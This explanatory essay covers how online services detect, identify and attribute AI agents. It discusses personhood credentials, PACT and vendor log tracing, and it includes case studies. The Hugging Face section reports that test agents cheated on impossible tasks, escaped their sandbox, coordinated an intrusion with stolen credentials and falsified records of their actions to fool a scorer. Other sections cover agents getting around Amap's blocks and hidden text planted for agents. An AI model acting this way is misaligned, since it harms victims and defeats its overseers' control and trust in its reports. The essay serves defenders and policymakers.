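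The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too. Amazon can evidently detect some undeclared agents, but the block doesn't show how many it misses.

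Amazon already knew which customer's account each Comet order came from, but it wanted a reliable sign that software was placing the order. A signed request would have provided that sign and identified Perplexity. But under the Ninth Circuit's reading of the hacking laws, the customer had accessed Amazon, not the company named in the signature.

That could change with the facts. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, suggests that the ruling could lead courts to look closely at how an agent's provider helps its users. If that help went beyond some undefined point, the provider would become the responsible party. A court would then want to know which computers sent the requests and who controlled them, and a signature does not record that.

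### When hiding pays

An invented example can illustrate the choice that a company like Perplexity faces. Suppose an agent gains 10 from a visit if it passes as a person and 5 if it declares itself, because the site gives agents a more limited service. An agent that hides and is caught loses 2. If $d$ is the chance of detection, the average gain from hiding is

$$10(1-d) - 2d = 10 - 12d.$$

This is more than 5 as long as $d$ is below 5/12, or about 42%.

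Now suppose the site attributes a quarter of the hidden agents it catches to a responsible company, which then loses 40 more in damages or lost business. Being caught costs an extra 10 on average, so hiding is worth $10 - 22d$. It now pays only while $d$ is below 5/22, or about 23%. With occasional attribution and a large penalty, the site can deter hiding with a much less accurate detector.

Finally, suppose that declaring an agent also reveals who its user is, and that users value their privacy at 2. Declaring is then worth only 3, and hiding is the better choice until $d$ reaches 7/22, or about 32%. To bring the threshold back down to 23%, the site would have to attribute 47% of the agents it catches instead of 25%. Requiring the user's identity therefore reduces some of the cooperation that attribution was meant to increase.

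All three thresholds come from one formula. With $H$ for the gain from hiding successfully, $D$ for the gain from declaring, $c$ for the privacy cost of declaring, $L$ for the loss when caught, $a$ for the share of caught agents that the site attributes and $F$ for the further loss, hiding pays while

$$d < \frac{H - D + c}{H + L + aF}.$$

The formula also applies to a site that turns declared agents away, as Amazon does. An agent then gains nothing by declaring itself, and without attribution it does better by hiding as long as the chance of detection is below 10/12, or 83%. The two-category detectors described above recognised between 61% and 66% of agents as something other than people. At that rate, an agent would do better by hiding on a site that refused declared agents, but not on one that gave them the limited service.

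The model treats each visit separately, although a site that catches an agent once may block it for good, and it holds the detection rate fixed although agents adapt. It also assumes that the party choosing to hide bears the loss, but a provider may decide that its agent won't declare itself, and a customer may lose an Amazon account as a result. The model omits the harm to people whom the site mistakes for agents and to companies that the site wrongly blames. A fraudster with stolen cards gains nothing from declaring under any of these rules, so the thresholds apply only to deployers with a legitimate business to protect.

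### What services want to know

A service that accepts agents usually wants to know more about a visitor than that it is an agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, lists liability as perhaps the most compelling reason for wanting this information. If an agent books a trip that exceeds its user's budget, somebody has to pay, and it helps to know which companies were involved and what the user had allowed. Services also want to keep out malicious visitors, manage their capacity and give agents information in a form they can use easily. Some also have a commercial motive, because an agent that buys exactly what its user asked for never sees an advertisement.

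Capacity is already a concern for public bodies. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. The objections came from people, and labelling them as AI-assisted would not have shown the municipality which ones had merit.

Loosemore proposes a set of checks called Know Your Agent, which a service runs each time an agent requests an action with real consequences. The service first checks the signature of whoever runs the agent, then checks that the user's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. Finally, it applies its own rules, such as a spending cap or a requirement that the user confirm again. If the action passes, the service carries it out and sends the user a receipt so they can challenge the action.

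Only the service's own limits work on an agent that doesn't declare itself. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence of who controls the account, not as proof that a human acted. A spending cap protects a customer equally well from a thief, an agent's error and a mistyped number, without the service having to know which it is dealing with. If the service does need to know, it could ask for a credential proving that a person is present, or look the agent up in a state register like those Estonia and some US legislators have proposed.

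Other proposals involve keeping much fuller records. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) recommend making agents' identities and actions traceable over time and across systems, including what each agent had permission to do. Their main reason is that agents hand work to other agents, so an investigator who sees only the last agent in the chain can't work out who gave the original instruction or where things went wrong.

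### Linking one person's visits

Flanagan objects that such records could expose the people who use agents. A service can identify software as an agent without identifying its user, but the information that services exchange to trust the agent may identify the user. The clearest danger is an identifier that stays the same across sites. If a person's agent presents the same identifier to a shop, a clinic and a recruitment site, and the shop has a delivery address, the three can combine their records to attach a name to the medical appointment and the job search.

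Advertisers already track people across websites, but an agent's requests can reveal more about a person than a list of the pages they visited. Flanagan contrasts visiting several airlines' websites with asking an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates the user's medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record running from the user's intention to the final action, as in the IETF proposal, would contain all these details, though no single company in the transaction needs all of them.

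A few details in a request can narrow down which user it came from, even without a personal identifier. Suppose a provider has a million users and signs all their requests with the same key. A signed request might reveal a town where one in 1,000 of those users lives and an accessibility need that one in 200 of them has. If the two are unrelated, about five users match both.

The services' case is strongest where a user has an account and the agent can spend money or change a record. The service already knows who the customer is, so the customer loses little extra privacy if it also learns that an agent is acting, and within what limits. The case is much weaker for reading a news page or comparing prices, which people can do without giving their names. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm that an agent has permission to do something without necessarily learning who gave that permission.

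Providers could give each website a different identifier for the same user. A shop would recognise a returning customer's agent, but could not use the identifier to link that customer to a patient at a clinic. If something went wrong, the shop could report the identifier and the time of the order to the provider, which could find the account in its records. The user would depend on the provider to keep those records secure and to refuse unjustified requests for them.

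## Credentials that prove a person is present

A website cannot tell whether an unsigned request came from a person or from an agent hiding what it is. It can instead ask visitors to prove that they are people, and treat any who can't as possibly automated. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to do this without giving their names. A personhood credential is digital proof that its holder is a real person, and it reveals nothing else about them.

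Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s. Adler and colleagues argued that AI had made them urgent, because programs could now solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Their scheme relied on AI being unable, as of 2024, to pass as a human in the physical world or to break advanced cryptography. The first limit stops an AI from obtaining a credential and the second stops it from forging one, so the scheme works only while both hold.

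The 2024 paper "Personhood Credentials" sets two requirements for these credentials. An issuer must give each person no more than one, and it must be impossible to link a person's activity at different services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

### How a credential works

Suppose a discussion forum wants to allow one account per person, and Maria wants to join.

1. Enrolment. An issuer checks that Maria is a person and has not enrolled before, perhaps from her passport, a scan of her iris or the word of people it already trusts. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys and never sees the secret.
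2. Proof. When Maria signs up, her phone proves to the forum that it holds the secret for one of the keys on the list, without revealing which.
3. Pseudonym. The phone calculates a number from her secret and the forum's name, and proves that it did so correctly. The forum stores the number. If Maria tries to open a second account, the same number comes out and the forum refuses.
4. Renewal. The credential expires after a time, which limits the use of a stolen or sold one.

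The second step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing more. A classic version, due to the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, works as follows for a single key. Maria's secret is $x$ and her public key is $y = g^x$, where $g$ is a public number and the arithmetic wraps around in a way that makes it infeasible to work back from $y$ to $x$. Her phone picks a random number $r$ and sends $t = g^r$. The forum replies with a random challenge $c$, the phone answers with $s = r + cx$, and the forum checks that

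$$g^s = t\,y^c.$$

A phone without the secret could pass only by guessing $c$ in advance, choosing $s$, and then computing a $t$ to fit. The forum could use the same method to make a convincing record of the exchange by itself, so it can't learn anything about $x$ from the real record.

The trick also hides Maria's key among the others. Her phone fakes a proof for every other key on the list, using challenges it chose in advance, and gives a genuine proof for its own. All the challenges must add up to the one the forum sent, so at least one proof must be genuine, but the forum can't tell which. This would be slow with millions of keys, so practical systems use more compact proofs. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that one such system, Longfellow, can prove in under a second on a phone that someone holds a valid digital identity document, although its published version also discloses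 at least one detail from the document.

The number in the third step is a service-specific pseudonym. The forum receives $H(x, \text{forum})$ and a shop receives $H(x, \text{shop})$, where $H$ is a function that scrambles its input irreversibly. Without the secret $x$, nobody can tell that the two numbers belong to the same person. An issuer that knew everyone's secret could calculate all their pseudonyms, so Maria's phone has to create the secret itself.

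The forum therefore learns that somebody with a credential opened the account and whether that person already had an account, but not who the person is. It can still ban Maria and keep her from coming back, which is one of the main reasons services want to identify people. However, it has no evidence that Maria, rather than an AI agent she uses, writes the posts.

The limit of one account also depends on how many issuers the forum accepts. If it accepts three, a person could hold three accounts. Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part in online life.

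### Deployments and rival designs

The largest working system belongs to World, a project that scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Adler and colleagues cite World's July 2024 announcement of 6 million sign-ups, and Porcelli gives World's own latest count as about 18 million verified people. World's co-founder, Sam Altman, also runs OpenAI, where Adler and Hitzig worked when they wrote their proposal, though the paper endorses no particular system. Singal (2026) reported in October, in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, that World has since launched tools for banks that include checks on AI agents.

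These credentials could also be based on the European Union's planned digital wallet, which will contain state-issued identity data. Member states have until December 2026 to offer it to residents for free. Porcelli proposes that a person show this data to one issuer and receive a limited number of anonymous tokens, then spend one token per session at each website. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later. However, a person could get around the limit, because the current wallet design lets users delete the pseudonym the issuer uses to enforce it, create another and collect a second set of tokens.

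In June 2026 Cloudflare, Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify announced work on PACT, a system for limiting how much each visitor to a site can do. It doesn't try to prove that the visitor is a person. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that this limit is all a site needs to stop mass abuse. The limit can rest on anything that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or a long-standing account. The company that knows about the subscription vouches for the user, and cryptography hides which company it was. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a July draft, sets out the underlying protocol.

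PACT gives a site less evidence about whether a visitor is an AI than a personhood credential would, because a bot with a paid subscription passes. That may be acceptable to a site that wants to stop mass spam and doesn't need to know who wrote each comment. rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that the system would hurt legitimate visitors whom no issuer knows, including web archives, security researchers and users of Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses. Mozilla answers that visitors without a voucher would face the same puzzles and sign-up forms as today. This should satisfy most Tor users, but it does little to help an archive's crawler.

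### Lending the credential to an agent

Maria can give her phone's credential, or the account she opened with it, to an AI agent. The forum then mistakes the agent for a person, so detection fails. Attribution gets no worse, because the credential never identified anyone. Maria keeps her privacy, which also protects her from being caught. Porcelli openly accepts this and treats a program that acts with its owner's permission as a legitimate visitor.

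The credential does limit the scale of the deception. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who lets an agent run a dating profile to deceive people. The agent can still do harm, but it can run only one profile, when it might otherwise have run hundreds.

A fraudster who wants more profiles has to borrow or buy other people's credentials. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median of $25. If a credential cost that much to borrow, a thousand profiles would cost $25,000. That would deter a spammer who earns a few cents per account, but probably not someone trying to sway an election.

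Such a trade has already happened on Idena, an early system that verified people by having them all take a test at the same time. Organisers gathered participants into hidden pools and controlled their keys, at best paying them for access. According to research that Porcelli cites, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022.

Cryptographers have proposed ways to make lending a credential riskier for its owner. In one design, anyone who can use the credential can also steal the secret behind it, so Maria would have to trust a borrower with everything the credential unlocks. Another design reveals the owner's identity if the credential is used too many times in one place. Neither is part of a standard, and neither would stop Maria from lending the credential to an agent that runs on her own phone and that she has no reason to distrust.

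### People who cannot get a credential

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, or roughly one person in ten. Suppose everyone else has a credential, no agent has borrowed one, and a forum treats every visitor without one as an agent. If agents make 100 of the forum's 10,000 visits, it will flag all 100, along with about 990 visits by people, so only about 9% of its flags will be correct.

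The result looks much better if half the visits are automated, which is close to Porcelli's figure for all web traffic. The forum would then flag 5,000 automated visits and 500 human ones, so 91% of the flags would be correct, but it would still turn away one person in ten.

Detection fails here because the test flags people as machines. Attribution is unaffected. Privacy may suffer indirectly if the forum lets people without a credential upload a photo of another document with their name on it instead.

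The real systems leave out far more people than this example does. World's 18 million users are about 0.2% of the global population. Its app is available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human. Porcelli's scheme excludes people from outside the EU and anyone without a suitable personal device. It also gives governments a new power to stop someone from collecting more tokens by revoking their identity data.

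Accepting more issuers would reach more people but would also let each fraudster open more accounts. Adler and colleagues also suggest that services use credentials to unlock extra features and leave the basic service open to all. A forum could, for example, let anyone post but count only verified accounts in a poll.

### An issuer that works with the services

Maria's issuer has her name and perhaps her public key, and the forum has her pseudonym and posts. In the design above, even if the two secretly combine their records, they cannot link her name to her pseudonym, because neither the proof nor the pseudonym reveals the key.

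Other designs offer weaker protection. Since 2022, Apple devices have been able to skip some puzzles by presenting tokens based on a check of the device. Mozilla points out that the two parties that supply these tokens could track users if they colluded. Porcelli's tokens are safer, but their timing can still reveal who a visitor is. If only three people collected tokens in the minute before a visit, the visitor is probably one of those three. A phone can avoid this by collecting its tokens well in advance. The issuer could also secretly identify people by signing each person's tokens with a different key, so phones must accept only a key that the issuer has published for everyone.

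When these defences fail, Maria loses her privacy, and the issuer and the forum can link her activity to her name without approval from a court or anyone else. Even when the issuer learns nothing about visits, it may know who has enrolled, which could be dangerous in a country where wanting anonymity is considered suspicious.

A dishonest issuer can also undermine detection by giving credentials to programs. The programs' proofs would be genuine, so checking them would not reveal the abuse. Services would have to notice it some other way and stop accepting that issuer. PACT makes the abuse harder to notice because it hides from a site which issuer vouched for a visitor. Mozilla proposes computing a score for each issuer from encrypted reports, so that a site can see which issuers' users cause trouble without learning who vouched for any individual.

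### Vouching anonymously for an agent

Since people will lend their credentials to agents anyway, some designs let them do it openly. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent carry proof that it acts on behalf of a real person, without revealing who. They expect honest deployers to volunteer this proof, so an agent without it would look suspicious. Missing proof seems to be weak grounds for suspicion while so few people have credentials.

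World released a version of this in March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes how a verified person delegates a World ID to an agent. AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, charges for emails beyond a free limit but gives agents backed by a verified person three extra free emails. It looks up the agent's wallet, the account the agent uses to sign and pay, in a registry that returns an anonymous ID for the person. If an agent uses the same wallet at several services, those services can link its visits without learning its owner's name.

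Under PACT, an agent could carry its user's credentials, or the company that runs the agent could vouch for it. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an IETF draft by individual contributors, would let a site learn only that a bot belongs to an authorised group, such as bots whose operators have promised to behave well. Web Bot Auth, by contrast, identifies the agent's provider.

Suppose an agent on an online marketplace takes $400 from Tom for a camera and never sends the camera. The agent's credential shows that a real person vouched for it. Tom can ask the marketplace to ban that person. The ban will also cover any other agents the person has vouched for there, because they all share one pseudonym. The marketplace may also discover that the rival bidders who drove up the price belonged to the same person.

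Tom cannot get a name from the credential. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that suing the principal requires identifying them, which a personhood credential alone does not allow. He might get his $400 back if the marketplace was holding the payment, or if the payment can be traced to someone. The banned person can start again at another marketplace under a different pseudonym.

The designs differ in how much they would help Tom. With Porcelli's tokens, the marketplace could not even impose the ban, because it could not link one session to another, and the issuer never sees what happened in any of them. Under PACT, a company that manages limits for many sites could refuse to renew the agent's credential, which would cut off its access to all of them. A lawsuit would require an escrowed identity, as in China's identity system for AI agents, which would give somebody the power to identify every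 user.

Relying on these credentials assumes that the victim dealt with the agent through a service that asked for one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on the legal liability of AI agents, notes that voluntary verification works only where people can choose whom they deal with. Its example is a pedestrian struck by an AI-operated vehicle, who had no chance to ask for proof.

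## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had no credentials of their own and got in partly by using stolen ones. Hugging Face worked out within days that the intruder was an AI, but not whose it was. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI knew that some of its agents had misbehaved, but not that they had attacked another company. The two companies did not realise until 20 July that they were investigating the same incident.

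### Who knew what, and when

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into practice software through one particular flaw. The independent evaluator METR later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that perhaps 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some came to think that Hugging Face might hold useful information about the test.

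Most of the following dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

1. 27 June. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages in a shared software store. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.
2. 5 July. The store had crashed, and staff found that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and testing resumed on 7 July.
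3. 8 to 13 July. Agents reached the internet on 8 July. By 11 July, a Saturday, they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one machine to broad control of several groups of machines.
4. 13 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.
5. 16 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model.
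6. 17 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.
7. 19 July. A new alert led OpenAI to ExploitGym agents that were attacking its own systems. Nothing yet suggested a link to Hugging Face.
8. 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.
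9. 21 July. OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the discovery to "earlier this week", which fits Monday, 13 July. It does not give the exact day Hugging Face concluded that the intruder was an agent. The evidence was that the intruder took many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived machines and resembled software that security researchers use to run agents. In a later reconstruction, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. An ordinary script can also act that fast, so the resemblance to agent software was probably the better clue.

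The matching credentials alone did not prove the link, because some of the credentials that the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where someone else could have found them. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside storage account and the network name of OpenAI's software store. An unrelated attacker is very unlikely to have left all three clues.

### The organisation, the model and the agent

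The public got answers to different questions at different times.

| Question | 16 July | 21 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or person? | AI agents | AI agents | AI agents |
| Which organisation? | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Which model? | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model | About 95% an internal research prototype, about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Which agent? | Unknown | Unknown | About 700 took part, some identifiable by names they had chosen |

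The organisation behind the agents was hard to identify because they worked through other people's machines and accounts. They had taken over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they kept files in a stranger's storage account. An investigator who stopped at the first name in the traffic would have accused a victim. Even OpenAI's network name did not prove that OpenAI was responsible, since the intruder might have broken into OpenAI too. It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed that name or whether it recognised it.

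Hugging Face could not tell whether the model was a commercial one that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight one with no restrictions. Only OpenAI had the records to answer this. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it corrected this description, explaining that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Customers could reasonably care about that difference, and they also needed to know that OpenAI had switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's usual safeguards for the test, so the model's name alone was a poor guide to how the public version would behave.

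Many agents contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. METR found that about 1,200 of them made contact on a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent, called 38148c, found working credentials and posted them for the others. It later found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data, which another agent reproduced. A different agent, JAN183411, was the first to run its own commands there. An investigator dividing responsibility among the agents would have to trace messages back to their writers, as METR did, and decide how much each contribution mattered.

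The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, falsifying the record of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. The cases it found were small tests, and according to their recorded reasoning, the agents wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, not human investigators. METR could not rule out having missed subtler cases. It had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR acknowledged that it might not have noticed if they had lied.

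METR's figures are still the best available because they are based on the agents' messages and on records from the company that ran the agents. But the figures cover only the period up to 13 July, which OpenAI chose.

### Stopping the attack and stopping its source

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in, but it closed the holes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, advised its users to do the same and told the police. It would have done nearly all of this for a human intruder, so for these steps it only needed to detect the intrusion. Knowing that the intruder was an AI mainly helped it decide how to investigate, since a person would have taken days to read the log and its own AI tools took hours.

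Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for this work, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials private. Hugging Face later benefited from being identifiable to OpenAI, which admitted it to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to OpenAI's models.

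METR found that activity had already dropped sharply before Hugging Face contained the attack, so containment may not be what ended it. A large share of the agents' runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. If those agents had still been running when Hugging Face shut them out, they might have tried again or gone elsewhere.

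Stopping the agents at their source required identifying them as OpenAI's. They no longer had access to Hugging Face after 13 July, but on 19 July they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there. If Hugging Face had recognised OpenAI's network name by 17 July, when OpenAI called, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before that break-in. OpenAI eventually stopped the tests because of its own alert.

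Attribution also let OpenAI warn people whom Hugging Face could not have known about. Investigators found in OpenAI's records that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI notified the services' owners and told the maker of the software store about the flaws the agents had discovered.

On 27 June OpenAI's staff knew which company, which test and roughly which agents were behind the scanning, but they let the run continue. OpenAI admits in its report that earlier signals could have triggered an earlier response. The people in charge of incident response had not understood what the message board meant, so a better identifier on the traffic would not have given them the information they needed.

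### Investigations and a lawsuit

Once OpenAI had named itself, officials knew to direct their questions to the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states had jointly demanded answers. In August, Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

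California sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. No court has yet tested these allegations.

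The suit is about the company's conduct, so California does not have to prove which of the 700 agents did what, but it does matter what OpenAI could have expected. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the alert of 27 June looks like useful evidence for that claim. OpenAI answers that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, but they said so only after the July attack, so their statements are weak evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen.

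All of this depended on OpenAI searching its own records and admitting what it found. A criminal group running an open-weight model on its own machines would have had no reason to contact Hugging Face, and investigators might have traced the attack no further than the stranger's storage account.

### Anthropic's espionage case

In the other well-known case, the vendor saw the attack first. In September 2025, Anthropic detected accounts using Claude Code, its coding agent, against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts, informed victims and published a report in November.

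Anthropic could tell that an AI was involved, and which model it was, because the attackers' instructions passed through its own service. It still had to work out who the targets were, which it could do from the sessions. The drawback is that customers lose privacy, because a vendor can find such sessions only by monitoring what its customers do, and nearly all of them are doing nothing wrong.

Anthropic also attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. This is a much bigger claim than linking the campaign to certain accounts, and it needs other evidence. An account's records might show payments, network addresses, working hours and choice of targets, but a state's hackers, a contractor working for itself and a rival trying to frame China could all produce similar records. Anthropic expressed high confidence, but outside security researchers complained that its report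 lacked the technical details needed to check the conclusion.

The uncertainty about the state link is easily lost in retelling. Mittelsteadt and colleagues call the link Anthropic's assessment in their introduction but present it as fact in their summary. Chocron and colleagues write of a "suspected" state-sponsored group, which is the safer wording. Whether a state was involved made no difference to banning accounts and warning victims, but a government considering sanctions would need a much firmer answer.

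A vendor sees less of an attack when the attackers divide their work among several vendors' models. In February 2026 researchers found that someone had used Claude and OpenAI's models together to break into Mexican government bodies. If either Anthropic or OpenAI had banned the attacker, the attacker would still have had the other company's models.

### Agents on Tencent's cloud

In October 2026, a group of independent researchers found agents whose owner they could not firmly establish. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 2,600 attempts by the agents between 28 September and 8 October to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. The agents were looking for answers to everyday questions, such as which zoo entrance most visitors navigate to. When Amap blocked them, they tried to get around its protections and used access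 keys that other people had accidentally published.

The agents were easy to detect because they sent much of their work through a public website scanner. The researchers called them a fleet rather than a swarm because they found no sign that the agents were coordinating.

Identifying the agents' owner was harder. Their code ran on Tencent's cloud, but a cloud company has many customers. The researchers also judged the setup "consistent with" that of Hunyuan, Tencent's own AI models, which makes Tencent a plausible owner, though someone else could have a similar setup. Some agents called themselves Claude, but the researchers think they were probably mistaken. A model can pick up another model's name from its training data, so an agent can confidently give the wrong answer when asked what it is.

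The researchers questioned the agents anyway. After discovering that agents had come across their preliminary report, they added hidden text to it, offering to look up data for any agent that asked. Several exchanges followed, and one agent replied that it was running in a restricted Tencent environment. Its reply is not fully independent evidence, because the preliminary findings already pointed to Tencent and the agent may have been repeating what it had read. Slashdot's *Researchers Are Tracking a Chinese AI 'Agent Fleet'* (2026) relayed those findings at the time.

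Whether the fleet was out of control also depends on who owned it. One agent explained that its operator was checking a fact about a map, which sounds like an ordinary assignment. The deployer may not have known about the workarounds, or may have accepted them as long as the agents returned answers. Amap could block the agents without knowing which was true. The partial attribution was still useful because it pointed the researchers to Tencent, and they sent the company a list of questions.

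### Whether detection should come first

Two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, Mittelsteadt and colleagues argued that governments and companies should make detecting offensive AI agents a strategic priority. They divide defence into four parts: slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, protecting likely targets, detecting attacks and disrupting attackers. They think detection deserves more attention because defenders cannot adapt to or disrupt an attack they have not noticed, and because policymakers have almost no data on how often such attacks happen. They expect detection to get harder as agents vary their behaviour, spread an attack over several vendors and strike many targets at once.

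The Hugging Face case supports the recommendation to have AI sort through security alerts, which is how the company noticed the intruder. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. Another recommendation is to build decoy systems that attract agents and reveal how they work. The invisible offer in the researchers' report was an improvised decoy of this kind.

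Their proposal for identifiers fits the July case less well. They want agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry a persistent, verifiable credential, which they count as a detection tool because it would generate data about agents' activity. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to be on the internet, so nobody would have issued them a credential for visiting Hugging Face. The lack of a credential could have made them stand out only if nearly every legitimate agent had one.

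Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose an exchange where AI vendors, cloud companies and others would share signs of attacks. This might have made the most difference in July. If Hugging Face had found the storage account and OpenAI's network name by 16 July and posted them to such an exchange, OpenAI could have recognised its own system that day, instead of calling the next day as a possible victim. Hugging Face had already detected the attack, so the exchange would have helped with attribution rather than detection.

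None of these cases tests the argument's most worrying prediction, that agents will learn to avoid notice. The fleet left its requests on a public website, and OpenAI's agents left recoverable traces of thousands of actions. Cases that nobody detected are missing from the record, so the known ones probably make detection look easier than it is. They still suggest that noticing an attack and finding its source can require different investments. Hugging Face could improve its own alarms, but it could not search OpenAI's records. To get around this, Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive content for an agent to read and asking vendors to search their logs for it.

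## Tracing an agent through the vendor's logs

Chocron and colleagues want to link what an agent's victim sees to an account in the vendor's logs. Their method works because the agent passes what it reads to its model, so distinctive content planted for the agent ends up in the logs next to an account. A watermark can't do this because it is carried in the model's output rather than its input.

### How the search works

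Suppose an agent poses as a landlord in chat messages and collects deposits on flats that don't exist. One of its targets goes to the police and lets an officer take over the conversation.

1. Planting. The officer writes a reply containing a distinctive signal, which Chocron and colleagues call a canary. It could be an invented reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent has to read the reply in order to answer it.
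2. Timing. The officer notes when the agent received the reply and allows a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. Request. The officer sends the signal and the time window to every vendor that takes part, because nothing in the chat shows which of them hosts the model.
4. Search. Each vendor checks the sessions that were active in the window and ranks those that match. The officer doesn't see any unrelated sessions.
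5. Result. A vendor with a match can deal with the account itself or pass the match to the officer for further investigation or legal process.

The authority making the request could be the police, a platform's abuse team, or a company that runs internet infrastructure, as long as it is accountable and the vendor can verify who it is.

The officer can act immediately because the agent is already in a conversation. If an agent decides where to go, investigators have to predict its path and leave the signal along it. For example, if it is working through a company's staff list, they can plant the signal with the next employees on the list. If they guess wrong, the trace fails, but it casts no suspicion on anyone, because an agent that never reads the signal produces no match.

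The time window keeps the search manageable because only the sessions running at that moment need to be checked, not the whole log. Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact strings in up to 13,000 sessions and found that search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. A large vendor would have many more sessions to check, though it could split the work among many machines.

### Exact strings

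An exact string is enough to trace a deployer who isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search found every planted string that reached the model, but some strings were lost on the way. Speech recognition can transcribe a code wrongly, and an agent's software may summarise a page before the model reads it. Strings in a web page's visible text were generally the most likely to reach the model. Each kind of visible string did so more than 60% of the time, even when another AI model had first extracted the page's content.

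Any long enough passage can serve as a signal if no other session in the window contains it, so sometimes nobody needs to plant one. An agent that buys from a shop may read an order number on the confirmation page, so Angie Chua's stationery shop might already have had a signal for each of its mysterious orders.

US investigators have already found an account in a similar way. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a case in which the administrator of several websites for child sexual abuse material told an undercover investigator about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The government then obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account they came from, and OpenAI apparently complied. This was the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. A person had written the prompts, but OpenAI's task was the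 same as in tracing an agent.

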